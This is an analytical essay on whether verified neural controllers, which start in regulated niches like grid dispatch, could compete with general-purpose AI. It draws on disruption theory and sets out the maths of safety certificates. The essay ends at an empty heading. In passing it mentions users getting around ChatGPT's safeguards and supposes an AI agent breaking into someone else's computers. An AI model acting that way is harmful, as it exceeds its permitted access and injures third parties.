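# Whether niche wins in verified AI controllers carry over to competitiveness in general-purpose AI

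## Verified controllers, general-purpose models and the alignment tax

A verified controller is a system that chooses actions for a physical or operational process (a power grid, an aircraft, a medical device) and comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the process, so it may not hold in practice if that model is inaccurate. A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The most capable of these at any given time, together with the firms that build them, are called the frontier. Frontier developers test their models for dangerous behaviour but cannot prove its absence, and some safety researchers want to make such proofs possible. Regulated industries already expect strong evidence of safety, so they look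 like natural first customers for AI that carries a proof. It is much less clear whether success with those customers could ever make verified AI competitive with general-purpose models.

Power grids provide a good example of the narrow kind of system. A grid operator must decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, without overloading a line or letting a voltage leave its permitted band. Engineers call this the AC optimal power flow problem, and solving it exactly takes a lot of computing. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to imitate a conventional solver on benchmark grids of 57 to 793 buses (a bus is a junction where lines, generators or loads connect). One design outputs the generator settings and ran 40 to 140 times as fast as the solver. Another outputs the voltage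 at every bus and ran at least 6,780 times as fast. Both scored at least 95.8% on cost optimality.

Speed alone would not get a neural network into a control room. So Giraud and colleagues also computed, for every pattern of demand within a stated range, a ceiling on how far the network's choices could push a quantity past its limit. The ceilings are not all zero. For the design that outputs generator settings, the proven worst violation of generator voltage was zero on the 118-bus grid but as much as a tenth of the nominal voltage on others. The ceilings also came out higher than the worst violations in 5,000 test cases, partly because tests miss rare cases and partly, one suspects, because a ceiling can be loose. "Safe" here means something quite exact, then: for any demand in the range, no limit gives way by more than a certified amount. A utility that bought such a network would be paying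 for speed plus that one sentence. (Nobody was buying in this case. These were experiments on test grids.)

Customers buy a general-purpose model for its breadth. The same model writes code, answers medical questions and operates software tools, and customers need not decide in advance which of these to ask for. The work can be substantial. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme on verified AI, cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

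"Safe" is harder to define for a general-purpose model. Roughly, it means that the model should not do harmful things or help people do them, and in practice the evidence for this is that testers looked for bad behaviour and did not find too much. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. Testing can give strong evidence that a problem exists, but it gives little evidence about the prompts nobody tried.

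### What a guarantee consists of

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name guaranteed safe AI for approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Their definition has three parts, and the grid example happens to illustrate each of them:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's actions affect it. For the grid, this is the set of equations that relate voltages, currents and power, plus the range of demand.
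- A safety specification, which states formally which outcomes are acceptable, or how probable a bad one may be. For the grid, these are the limits on voltages, lines and generators.
- A verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that becomes accurate as computing time grows, rather than a proof that harm never occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues also do not specify how the AI system must be built, so it can be a black box as long as the verifier can certify its behaviour.

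The proof holds only relative to the world model. In the grid example, the model's equations include the layout of the network, so if a storm takes out a line, a proof for the old layout no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller issues new settings every five minutes and its world model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failing at each step. The lower bound is about 97% over a day (288 steps), but less than one in ten thousand over a year. The true probability could be far higher, but a bound that low provides no assurance, even though the proof contains no mistake. A useful guarantee over a year requires either a much better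 model of the grid or some way to notice when the model has stopped fitting.

Specifications are easier to write for controllers than for chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues call the task routine in automated controller design, where a specification might require that a robot not collide with anything or that a drone stay inside a region. They contrast this with specifying that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

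Grid control is an attractive niche because it already has a written definition of "safe". Developers who hope to expand from grids to general assistants can't count on having one there.

### The alignment tax and two kinds of competitiveness

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up by building a safe system instead of the best unsafe one. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, counts money, developer time, extra computing and lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the loss of all performance, where the choice is between an unsafe system and none.

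The usual way of reasoning about the tax comes from an April 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, cited in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*. One can find companies and governments willing to pay the tax, or reduce it by advancing kinds of algorithms that are easier to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. The hope for niche markets combines these approaches, since customers in regulated industries would pay the tax because they have to, and engineers would reduce it while serving them.

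The alignment tax probably has to be very low in a market where customers can switch suppliers easily. Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, because a supplier that is 10% more expensive than its competitors loses a lot of customers in the long run.

The size of the alignment tax depends on what the verified grid network is compared with. Giraud and colleagues report that training against worst-case violations did not compromise predictive performance, so the tax looks small compared with an unverified network for the same grid (mostly some extra work in training). Compared with a general-purpose model, on the tasks for which people buy such models, the tax is total, because the verified network can only turn a list of loads into a list of settings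 or voltages. Evidence that verification is a small burden inside a niche is therefore not evidence that it would be a small burden for a general-purpose system, or even possible.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two kinds. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build AI this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had proposed a similar split two months earlier, with date as a separate item. Hubinger wants both kinds alongside safety, and points out that doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't change what everyone else builds.

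Inside its niche, a verified controller can be competitive in both training and performance, since it may cost little to train and may outperform the conventional solver. Outside the niche, performance competitiveness is the obvious obstacle, but training competitiveness is also a bigger problem than it first appears. Hubinger defines it in terms of whether a team that is already ahead could adopt the safety approach without losing its lead. A firm that sells grid controllers has no lead in general-purpose AI, so it would have to catch up while paying for proofs that the leaders do without.

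### The claim under test

For success in a niche to make verified AI competitive in general, three things have to be true at once:

1. Winning the niche produces something that can move elsewhere: a better product that more buyers want, a reusable technique, money, or skilled people.
2. That thing is useful for building or selling general-purpose AI.
3. It helps verified systems more than it helps their rivals.

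A newcomer that sells verified AI controllers to regulated customers can use the revenue to fund research that is useful for AI in general. But if that research is just as useful to the firms already at the frontier, it won't narrow the newcomer's gap with them.

Suppose a niche win raises the capability of verified systems by a and that of their rivals by b, measured on the same scale. The win by itself narrows the gap only if a is larger than b. But the rivals also improve by some amount g for reasons unrelated to the niche. If verified systems improve only through the niche win, they gain ground only when a is larger than b + g. A niche win can therefore help verified systems more than their rivals and still leave them further behind than before.

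The value of b could be large because a general-purpose model can use specialised tools. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has tested a system called GridMind in which language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, carry out grid analysis. Trusted, tested tools calculate the numbers, and GridMind verifies them before the user sees them. The tests used standard grid models, and Argonne claims only that the tools are tested, not that they are proven correct. If someone added a verified dispatcher to these tools, its maker would earn a fee, and the language model could do a job that its tendency to make things up would otherwise rule out. That could be a good business for the toolmaker, and quite possibly good for the grid, but it would not make the toolmaker a competitor of OpenAI or Anthropic.

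The condition could still hold in other circumstances. A regulator might refuse any system that lacks its own proof, even a language model that calls a verified tool. Or the technique might work only on networks designed for verification from the start, so frontier firms could not simply add it to their existing models. Each possibility would need its own evidence, and strong sales in the energy sector would not provide it.

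As for who believes what, the published positions are mostly more modest than the full climb. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees. That is a claim about a method, and one can accept it without thinking that grid controllers will lead there. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of the programme that Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), takes on the objection that the economy would adopt only mainstream AI, and proposes to answer it with a working deployment in a valuable domain. But the thesis asks only that AI with guarantees deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, on the reasoning that this could be enough for the major players to agree to hold back. Even a sympathetic reader balked at that figure: *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*,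 a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it a "95% safety tax". (The £59m programme has since turned from uses such as grids towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.)

The nearest commercial case is Logical Intelligence, which aims its products at energy infrastructure, chip verification, robotics and advanced manufacturing, where buyers need certification and someone to hold liable before they can deploy anything. Every's *The AI Model Built for What LLMs Can't Do* (2026), an interview with the founder Eve Bodnia, includes a segment on why mission-critical industries have not adopted language models and how her company's approach could fill the gap, which is a clear pitch for a niche. However, the company's reasoning model, Kona, learns a score for the quality of a chain of reasoning, and a good score does not prove that the reasoning is correct. The proofs the company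 mentions come from its existing work on verifying software.

Logical Intelligence's website displays a WIRED headline about a "New Path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The company's own claim is more modest. In *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning*, it says it expects its tools to become "essential parts of the AGI ecosystem". Supplying a part that everybody needs can make a company rich, but the part also improves everybody's products, including those the company would have to beat.

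None of these works defends the whole route from a niche controller to a system that rivals frontier AI, so that route is better treated as a hypothesis and not attributed to anyone. The hypothesis is modeled on disruption theory from business research, which describes how a product that looks inferior can take hold in a small or neglected market, improve there, and eventually displace the firms that ignored it.

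## How niche products reach main markets, and whether verified AI fits the pattern

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed disruption theory largely from the history of hard disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s. Established buyers cared mostly about storage capacity, so most of what happened can be shown by comparing the capacity that drive makers offered each year with the capacity that buyers of a particular kind of computer could use. Both rose, but the capacity on offer rose faster. The *Disruptive Innovation* page on Christensen's website states this as a general rule that companies tend to innovate faster than their customers' needs evolve.

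The steeper line comes from what Christensen calls sustaining innovation. The World Economic Forum (2016) summarises this as any improvement, small or large, that lets a firm sell more to its most profitable customers. Firms have good reason to pursue it, since those customers ask for more capacity and pay for it. Eventually, though, the product overshoots what most buyers can use, and they won't pay much for another increase.

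Meanwhile, a newcomer finds buyers who want something else. In 1980 Seagate, a two-year-old company, introduced a 5.25-inch drive that held 5 megabytes. According to the Computer History Museum's *1980*, Seagate matched the size of an existing floppy drive to serve the booming market for desktop computers. Mainframe owners had plenty of space and gained little from a smaller drive, but desktop computers needed one to fit inside the machine. Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014) recounts how the pattern repeated with 3.5-inch drives for laptops and 2.5-inch drives for notebooks.

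Christensen argues that the established drive makers knew how to build small drives but held back because their existing customers didn't want them. Quantum, one of the most successful makers of 8-inch drives, missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely.

The small drives also kept improving. Eventually they had enough capacity for buyers of larger computers, who could then switch and benefit from the smaller size as well. Danneels, a management scholar who has criticised the theory, describes a product that starts below the mainstream buyers' minimum on the measure they value most, survives in a niche, and then improves past that minimum. The product can meet that minimum without matching the market leader. By the same logic, a verified system would need to be good enough for ordinary buyers of general-purpose models, even if it didn't equal the frontier.

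Christensen (2015), in *What is disruptive innovation*, allows only two kinds of starting point for disruption. A low-end foothold consists of existing customers who get more than they need and would accept a plainer product for less money. A new-market foothold consists of people who do not buy the product at all. Photocopiers are his example of the new-market kind. Xerox sold expensive machines to large corporations, while school librarians and bowling-league operators made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other firms offered them affordable personal copiers, and from there gradually built a major position in the market that Xerox valued.

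He applies the definition strictly. In the same article, he argues that Uber did not find a low-end foothold, because that would have required taxi companies to overshoot their customers' needs with cabs that were too plentiful and too clean. For new markets, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* recommends competing against "nonconsumption", where people cannot use the available products because they are too expensive or complex. Winning those people over is much easier than taking customers from an entrenched competitor.

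### When buyers accept a product made for someone else

Overshoot explains why buyers in the main market might stop paying for more performance, but not why they would want the newcomer's product. Ron Adner, a strategy researcher, addressed that question in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002). In his model, buyers won't consider a product below a minimum level of performance, whatever its price. Above that level, each further improvement is worth less to them than the one before, so price matters more and more.

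Adner then looks at how the preferences of two groups of buyers relate. Preference overlap is the extent to which an improvement valued by one group is also valued by the other. Preference symmetry is whether the overlap is equally strong in both directions. Firms stay in their own segments when there is little overlap, and end up competing for the same buyers when there is a lot in both directions. Disruption becomes likely when the overlap is lopsided, so that one firm's improvements appeal to its rival's customers but the rival's improvements don't appeal to the first firm's customers.

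A calculation much simpler than Adner's model shows how much depends on overlap. Suppose a niche product is G points short of the main market's minimum, which rises by m points a year. The product's maker improves it by r points a year for the niche customers, and buyers in the main market count only a share s of each improvement. The product catches up only if s × r is larger than m, and it then takes G / (s × r − m) years.

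With G = 50, r = 20 and m = 5, the product reaches main-market buyers in just under four years if they count 90% of each improvement. If they count only 20%, it falls one point further behind every year. The maker works equally hard in both cases and pleases its niche customers equally well.

The needs of disk drive buyers in different markets overlapped a great deal. Desktop computer makers wanted more megabytes, as did buyers of bigger machines, so every gain in capacity that Seagate made for the desktop market brought its drives closer to what those other buyers required. The doctoral thesis *The Mechanisms that Drive Disruptive Innovation* built a market model that includes the structure of buyers' preferences and ran it on worldwide drive shipments for mainframes, minicomputers, desktops and portables. The model could reproduce the successive waves of disruption. This is decent evidence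 that the mechanism works as Christensen described in the disk drive industry, where he found it, but it doesn't show how many other industries are similar.

A technology can also change when it is applied in a new domain. Adner and Levinthal, in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* (2002), argue that apparent revolutions such as wireless communication and the internet came from shifts of this kind rather than from isolated breakthroughs. The new domain's demands then shape what engineers work on, and its resources limit how fast they can progress. A modest technology can change greatly in a domain with unfamiliar demands and ample resources, but it will probably change little if the demands are familiar and resources are scarce. So a firm that hopes to expand beyond a niche should consider what its customers will ask for next, as well as how much they can spend.

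### How well the theory fits its own examples

Surprisingly few studies have tested the theory of disruptive innovation, given its influence. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh published the best-known test in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took the 77 cases that Christensen discusses in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and, with Michael Raynor, in *The Innovator's Solution*, and asked at least one expert on each case whether four elements of the theory were present. To avoid leading the experts, they did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation.

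| Element of the theory | Cases that had it (of 77) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firms were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 22% |
| Leading firms were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Leading firms floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The cases that fit the theory well include Salesforce, Amazon and Intuit's QuickBooks. The theory scored worst on overshoot. Even in computing, where King and Baatartogtokh had expected overshoot to be common, the experts thought it was infrequent. For instance, when local computer networks got faster, customers found ways to use the extra bandwidth.

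The number of experts was small. *Deflating Disruption Theory*, from the Tuck School of Business, where King then taught, gives 79, while *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) gives 82. That is roughly one expert per case, so a single person's judgement settled most cases. The scoring, however, favoured Christensen. If experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the element as present, and leading firms had only to lose substantial market share to count as having "floundered". Random mistakes are also unlikely to explain the low count for overshoot. For overshoot to be present in just over half of the cases, 22 of the 60 negative verdicts would have to be wrong.

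The journal published several replies. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objects that more than 40 articles had already tested the theory, that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries, and that the theory has more than four elements. The objection about sample size is fair, but the one about missing elements is weaker, because adding requirements cannot increase the number of cases that meet all of them.

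Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offers a more useful criticism in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He would discard the 24 cases in which leading firms weren't improving, since the theory only concerns well-run firms. He would also ignore overshoot, which he calls a sideshow, because a firm can serve its current customers perfectly and still lose to a newcomer. The remaining question is how many of the other 53 cases ended in real failure, a stricter standard than floundering. We can't work that out from the table's totals. Even by the looser standard, they only show that the number is between 24 and 48.

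Baatartogtokh replied to Gans in the comments, arguing that overshoot can't be dropped because it is the reason leading firms leave some customers unserved. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked all 77 cases themselves.

The selection problem Baatartogtokh remarked on makes these numbers a poor guide to the odds of disruption. The list contains successes and predicted successes, and it leaves out the many newcomers that found a niche and stayed there or went bankrupt. Leading firms floundered in 62% of the listed cases, but the chance that a new niche firm will topple a leader must be far lower. The 9% measures how closely Christensen's favourite examples resemble his description, not how often disruption happens.

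King and Baatartogtokh still value the theory as a warning about complacent managers, but they think other forces explain many of the outcomes. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions had increased the advantages of scale, which left room for fewer firms. In at least 30%, newcomers outnumbered the established firms and so found more of the good business models. Neither pattern is encouraging for a small group of verified-AI companies that would have to compete with developers that have some of the largest training budgets in the world.

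### Do buyers have more capability than they can use?

The main measure of a general-purpose model's performance is roughly the range and difficulty of the work it can do. If models could do more than buyers needed, buyers would stop paying extra for the next model and choose on some other basis. Reliability would be an obvious candidate, and that would give verified AI a chance to enter the main market.

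Some buyers surely have more performance than they need already. A person who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails gains little from a model that can reimplement a bioinformatics toolkit. But buyers as a group keep paying for stronger models, and many of them respond to a better model by giving it harder work. Someone who used to delegate an hour's programming tries delegating a day's. King and Baatartogtokh's experts described the same pattern in computer networks. As buyers' demands grow, so does the level of performance that would count as overshoot. If overshoot were general, a supplier could give up a tenth of its model's performance and lose hardly any customers. Jan Leike's warning that a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive assumes that it could not.

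A model can be more capable than a buyer needs and still not be reliable enough. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It reports horizons at 50% and 80% success, and the 80% horizon is shorter. A simple assumption gives a rough estimate of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of task, its horizon at success probability p is its 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5.

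Imagine a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours. On this assumption:

- its 80% horizon is about 3 hours and 13 minutes
- its 99% horizon is just under 9 minutes
- its 99.9% horizon is less than a minute

These figures are illustrative, not METR's measurements, and real failure rates may not be constant. The ten-hour figure is the relevant one for a programmer who can check the result and run the job again. An operator who can't undo a mistake needs the figure for 99.9% reliability or higher, and would find that the same model falls far short.

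So reliability is in short supply, but that doesn't mean the market fits Christensen's pattern. In his account, buyers already have more than they need of a product's main kind of performance and are looking for something else. Buyers who want a model to complete the same tasks more often still want more of the main kind of performance. Such improvements are sustaining innovations, which established firms are organised to deliver and have strong reasons to pursue.

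*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a Windows on Theory essay by a Harvard faculty member, describes safety as one of an AI system's capabilities and predicts that it will become critical for usefulness as models start to act on their own. If this is right, frontier firms will want safer agents for the same commercial reasons that they want agents that write better code. But the essay also argues that markets can't be trusted to deliver this safety in time. Aviation took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre by roughly a factor of a hundred, even though everyone involved had a strong interest in safety. AI is changing much faster than aircraft did, and it can go wrong in many more ways than a flight can.

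This kind of gap, where AI agents are already in use but the means of trusting them lag behind, is probably the best commercial argument for verified AI. Serious incidents involving agents would widen it. A company whose agent had just broken into someone else's computers would presumably pay a lot to be sure it couldn't happen again.

But it could spend that money on restricting what the agent can access, having a person approve each risky step, or paying for constant monitoring. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that for truly dangerous uses, detection is more important than prevention, and that monitoring a model may come to require more computing than running it. Frontier firms can sell all of these safeguards without proving anything. Demand for assurance becomes demand for verified AI only where buyers insist on a proof. Contracts that required a formal guarantee for a general-purpose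 agent would be much better evidence of such demand than a general rise in safety spending.

### Regulated customers as a foothold

Christensen's footholds are markets with undemanding customers. The bowling league did not need a copier that could handle a corporation's workload, and it had nothing better to compare a simple copier with. Grid operators and aircraft makers, by contrast, are among the most demanding customers. They don't fit the low-end definition, because nobody sells to them by offering a plainer product with weaker evidence of safety.

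The new-market definition fits somewhat better. A grid operator that keeps neural networks out of its control room for lack of evidence is, in a sense, a nonconsumer of AI, and a proof might persuade it to adopt them. But unlike the librarians who couldn't afford a Xerox copier, the operator can afford a neural network and already has a conventional solver that does the job more slowly. The newcomer therefore has to beat an existing product at the same job, which is what the advice about nonconsumption is meant to avoid.

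A foothold also has to let the newcomer learn quickly from a product that isn't very good yet. Certification slows this learning. If a regulator must approve each new version before anyone can use it, the firm releases fewer versions and hears about fewer mistakes, which makes r smaller in the arithmetic above. Frontier firms can release an imperfect model, watch what customers do with it and release another.

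*Case Article—Seagate–Quantum*, a teaching case for business students, contrasts low-end encroachment, in which a new product moves up from the bottom of the market, with high-end encroachment. A product that encroaches from the high end wins the most demanding buyers first and spreads to the rest later, typically as it becomes cheaper. Verified controllers look more like high-end encroachment. In Christensen's account, a newcomer's main protection is that established firms see no reason to care about its customers. High-end encroachment gives up that protection, because established firms notice a product that wins over the most demanding buyers in their industry.

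Certification might also provide protection. If frontier firms could not get their models approved for grid control, a verified-AI company would have the niche to itself. King and Baatartogtokh found comparable barriers among their cases. Accreditation rules limited how much online teaching American law schools could offer, and until 1978 US airlines could not compete on price. They counted such barriers against Christensen's theory, which holds that established firms are able to respond but fail to. By the same reasoning, a rule that keeps frontier firms out of grid control would not help a verified-AI company compete in the market for coding assistants.

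King concludes from his cases that established firms seldom ignore newcomers, even when the product looks disruptive, so frontier firms won't necessarily ignore this niche just because it is small. A startup in one of Christensen's own teaching cases planned to sell a very thin camera and hoped that the big manufacturers would pay no attention. One of them brought out a better product and drove the startup from the market.

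### What niche customers would ask for next

If a firm gets established in grid control, its customers will want the next product to handle larger networks, prove tighter limits on the worst violation, and keep its guarantee when a storm takes out a line. These problems are hard, but solving them would do almost nothing for someone who wants a model to draft a contract or fix a program. In the arithmetic, s is close to zero, and no amount of work in the niche makes up for that.

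Buyers of general-purpose models would probably value a guarantee very highly, but they don't compare guarantees until a product meets Adner's minimum by being able to do the job at all. A grid controller can't do any of their jobs, so its proof is worth nothing to them. Desktop disk drives were in a much better position because even the early ones did what larger drives did, only less of it.

A more promising route is through neighbouring markets. A firm could move from power grids to chemical plants, then to factory robots, and then to machines that work among people. Customers in each market might value most of what the firm learned in the previous one, even if the first and last markets have hardly anything in common. Adner and Levinthal's work supports this idea up to a point, since each new market would place new demands on the technology and could change it in ways its makers hadn't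 planned.

Every move along this route requires a new world model and a new safety specification, and the specification gets harder to write as the product gets closer to a general assistant. The chain may therefore stop well short of general-purpose AI even if there is demand for the next step.

The buyers' minimum also keeps rising as frontier models improve and people get used to them, so m is not small. King and Baatartogtokh describe a similar case in medicine. Christensen and Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace radiation-based imaging, but rival methods improved so much that ultrasound ended up in specialised uses such as prenatal care.

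Price doesn't help verified AI much either. A disruptive product usually costs less, and a low price can win over buyers who already have enough performance. But a proof makes a system more expensive to build. A small verified network may be much cheaper to run than a large language model, but that saving only attracts buyers whose work the small network can do.

### General-purpose models as the newcomers

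The theory fits the facts better if the general-purpose model is treated as the new entrant and the verified controller as the established product. For control-room customers, the general-purpose model is inferior on reliability, the measure they value most, and it falls below their minimum in the way Danneels describes. But it offers breadth and convenience, since nobody has to build a new model for each plant and engineers can ask it questions in ordinary English.

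General-purpose AI also has a foothold in the work utilities do around the control room. Regulators don't need to certify this work in the same way, and it includes studying past faults, writing reports and setting up simulations. Argonne's GridMind, in which language models call trusted tools to analyse a grid, is an example. A model that proves useful there can gradually take on more sensitive tasks as it improves, and its makers can pay for the improvements with revenue from the other industries that use it.

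Adner's lopsided overlap also suggests that general-purpose models are more likely to invade the controller market than the other way round. Grid engineers benefit along with everybody else when a frontier firm makes its model better at following instructions and using tools, but nobody outside the industry benefits directly when a controller company proves a tighter limit on voltage.

The established products in these industries are conventional solvers and control software, which engineers already understand. The reversed story wrongly gives that position to learned controllers that come with a proof. A company selling verified neural networks would also be a newcomer, competing with both an entrenched product and general-purpose models coming up from below.

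It is also unclear whether the established products overshoot, meaning that customers pay for more assurance than they can use. In a warehouse where a heating failure would at worst make people uncomfortable for an afternoon, a proof about the heating system is probably more than anyone needs, and a general-purpose model that usually gets it right could take over that job. But when King and Baatartogtokh asked a medical expert whether surgery had overshot its patients' needs, he replied: "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" The idea sounds similarly strange for aircraft or power grids.

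Test results alone can't show that a general-purpose model meets a very high safety requirement. Modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. Suppose a regulator required the same failure rate from an AI system and accepted testing as evidence. By a standard statistical rule, to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in N, testers need about 3 × N independent trials without a failure. They would therefore need about 48 million trials under conditions that match real use, and would have to start again if an update changed how the model behaves.

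## How a learned controller is verified and how far the proof scales

Unlike a test, a proof covers every state in the world model at once. For a controller that is a neural network, researchers usually go through six steps:

1. Write the dynamics, a formula that gives the system's next state from its current state, the controller's action and any outside disturbance.
2. State the unsafe set, meaning the states that the system must never enter.
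3. Train the controller, typically in simulation.
4. Search for a certificate, a function of the state that proves the controller safe if it satisfies certain inequalities.
5. Check that the inequalities hold at every state, not just at sampled ones.
6. If the check turns up a state where they fail (a counterexample), add that state to the training data and train again.

Sometimes the system's dynamics are not known in advance. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) fits a model to recorded data, then trains and verifies the controller against that model. How well the proof applies to the real system therefore depends on how accurately the model describes it.

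### An example small enough to check by hand

Suppose the state is a single number x, such as how far a voltage is from its target. At each step the controller adds an action u and the world adds a disturbance w, so the next state is x + u + w. The world model limits w to between −0.1 and 0.1. The safe set is every x between −1 and 1, and the controller is meant to output u = −0.5x, which would halve x if there were no disturbance.

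The next state is then 0.5x + w. If x is in the safe set, 0.5x is at most 0.5 in size, so the next state is at most 0.6 in size and is still in the safe set. The same argument applies to every later step, which completes the proof.

A neural network trained to imitate this rule will get it slightly wrong. If its output differs from −0.5x by e, the next state can be as large as 0.6 + |e|, so the proof still holds as long as |e| is at most 0.4 throughout the safe set. Measuring e at a million points would not guarantee that |e| stays within 0.4 between them.

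A limit on how quickly e can change, called a Lipschitz bound, extends the check from the tested points to the states between them. Suppose e changes by at most 2 for each unit of x, and the safe set is divided into 20 cells of width 0.1. Every point is within 0.05 of the centre of its cell, so e differs by at most 0.1 from its value at the centre. If the deviation is at most 0.3 at all 20 centres, it is at most 0.4 everywhere in the safe set, so 20 evaluations are enough to bound it at infinitely many states.

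If the real disturbance can reach 0.6, even a perfect controller can't guarantee that the system stays in the safe set. A system that starts at 0 and is pushed the same way each time moves to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is outside the set. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model understates the disturbance. A perfect controller can tolerate disturbances of up to 0.5, while a network that deviates by the full 0.4 can tolerate only 0.1. A less accurate network therefore leaves less room for error in the world model.

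Proofs for real machines depend on similar numbers. *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026) certifies a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that must stay 10 cm away from an obstacle. The proof applies only if, in each fifth of a second, disturbances shift the drone's position by at most 8 mm and its speed by at most 2.5 cm per second along each axis.

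*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) compared a conventional controller with a mathematical certificate to neural controllers on physical hardware, including a quadrotor in an indoor flight cage. The certified controller took longer to finish its tasks and had limited robustness. One set of experiments doesn't make a case against certificates in general, but a buyer would want to see the flight results as well as the proof.

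### Three kinds of certificate

The proof above was short because no permitted step leads out of the safe set. With more variables, the safe set rarely has this property. For example, a drone may be clear of a wall but flying towards it too fast to stop. Engineers therefore look for a function that assigns every state a number, with values that rule out a bad outcome. Such a function may take hours of computing to find, but anyone who has it can check that it satisfies the required inequalities without knowing how it was found.

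A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down at a target state. It works rather like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions for a function V on a region that the system cannot leave:

- V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else in the region.
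- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(x) at every state in the region, for some κ greater than zero.

In the worked example without a disturbance, V(x) = |x| halves at every step, so κ is 0.5. With a disturbance, the system never quite settles, so Li and colleagues give a version in which each disturbance can add at most ν to V. The system then stays in the region where V ≤ ρ as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the largest tolerable disturbance is 0.5, as before.

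A barrier certificate proves only that the system never enters the unsafe set, and the system need not settle anywhere. In the simplest form given by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, it is a function B with three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η:

- B(x) ≤ γ at every starting state.
- B(x) ≥ η at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(next state) ≤ δ for every permitted disturbance.

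The value of B starts below δ and cannot rise above it, and B is greater than δ at every unsafe state. In the worked example, if the system starts within 0.5 of the target, B(x) = |x| satisfies all three conditions with γ = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and η = 1.

Both of these certificates deal with the worst permitted disturbance. If disturbances are random and occasionally large, the worst case may be unsafe whatever the controller does, and the most anyone can prove is a probability. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this purpose. (A supermartingale, in probability theory, is a random quantity that is not expected to rise.) For a required probability p, it is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

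- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V at the next step is lower than V(x) by at least some fixed ε greater than zero.

If such a function V exists, the system has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set. For p = 99%, V must be at least 100 in every unsafe state. A gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt and plays only unfavourable games has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100, and the same mathematics limits the chance that V ever reaches 100.

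This bound does not depend on the number of steps, so it holds for as long as the system runs. It assumes that the model has the right probabilities for the disturbances, and it does not include the growing chance that the model itself is wrong.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

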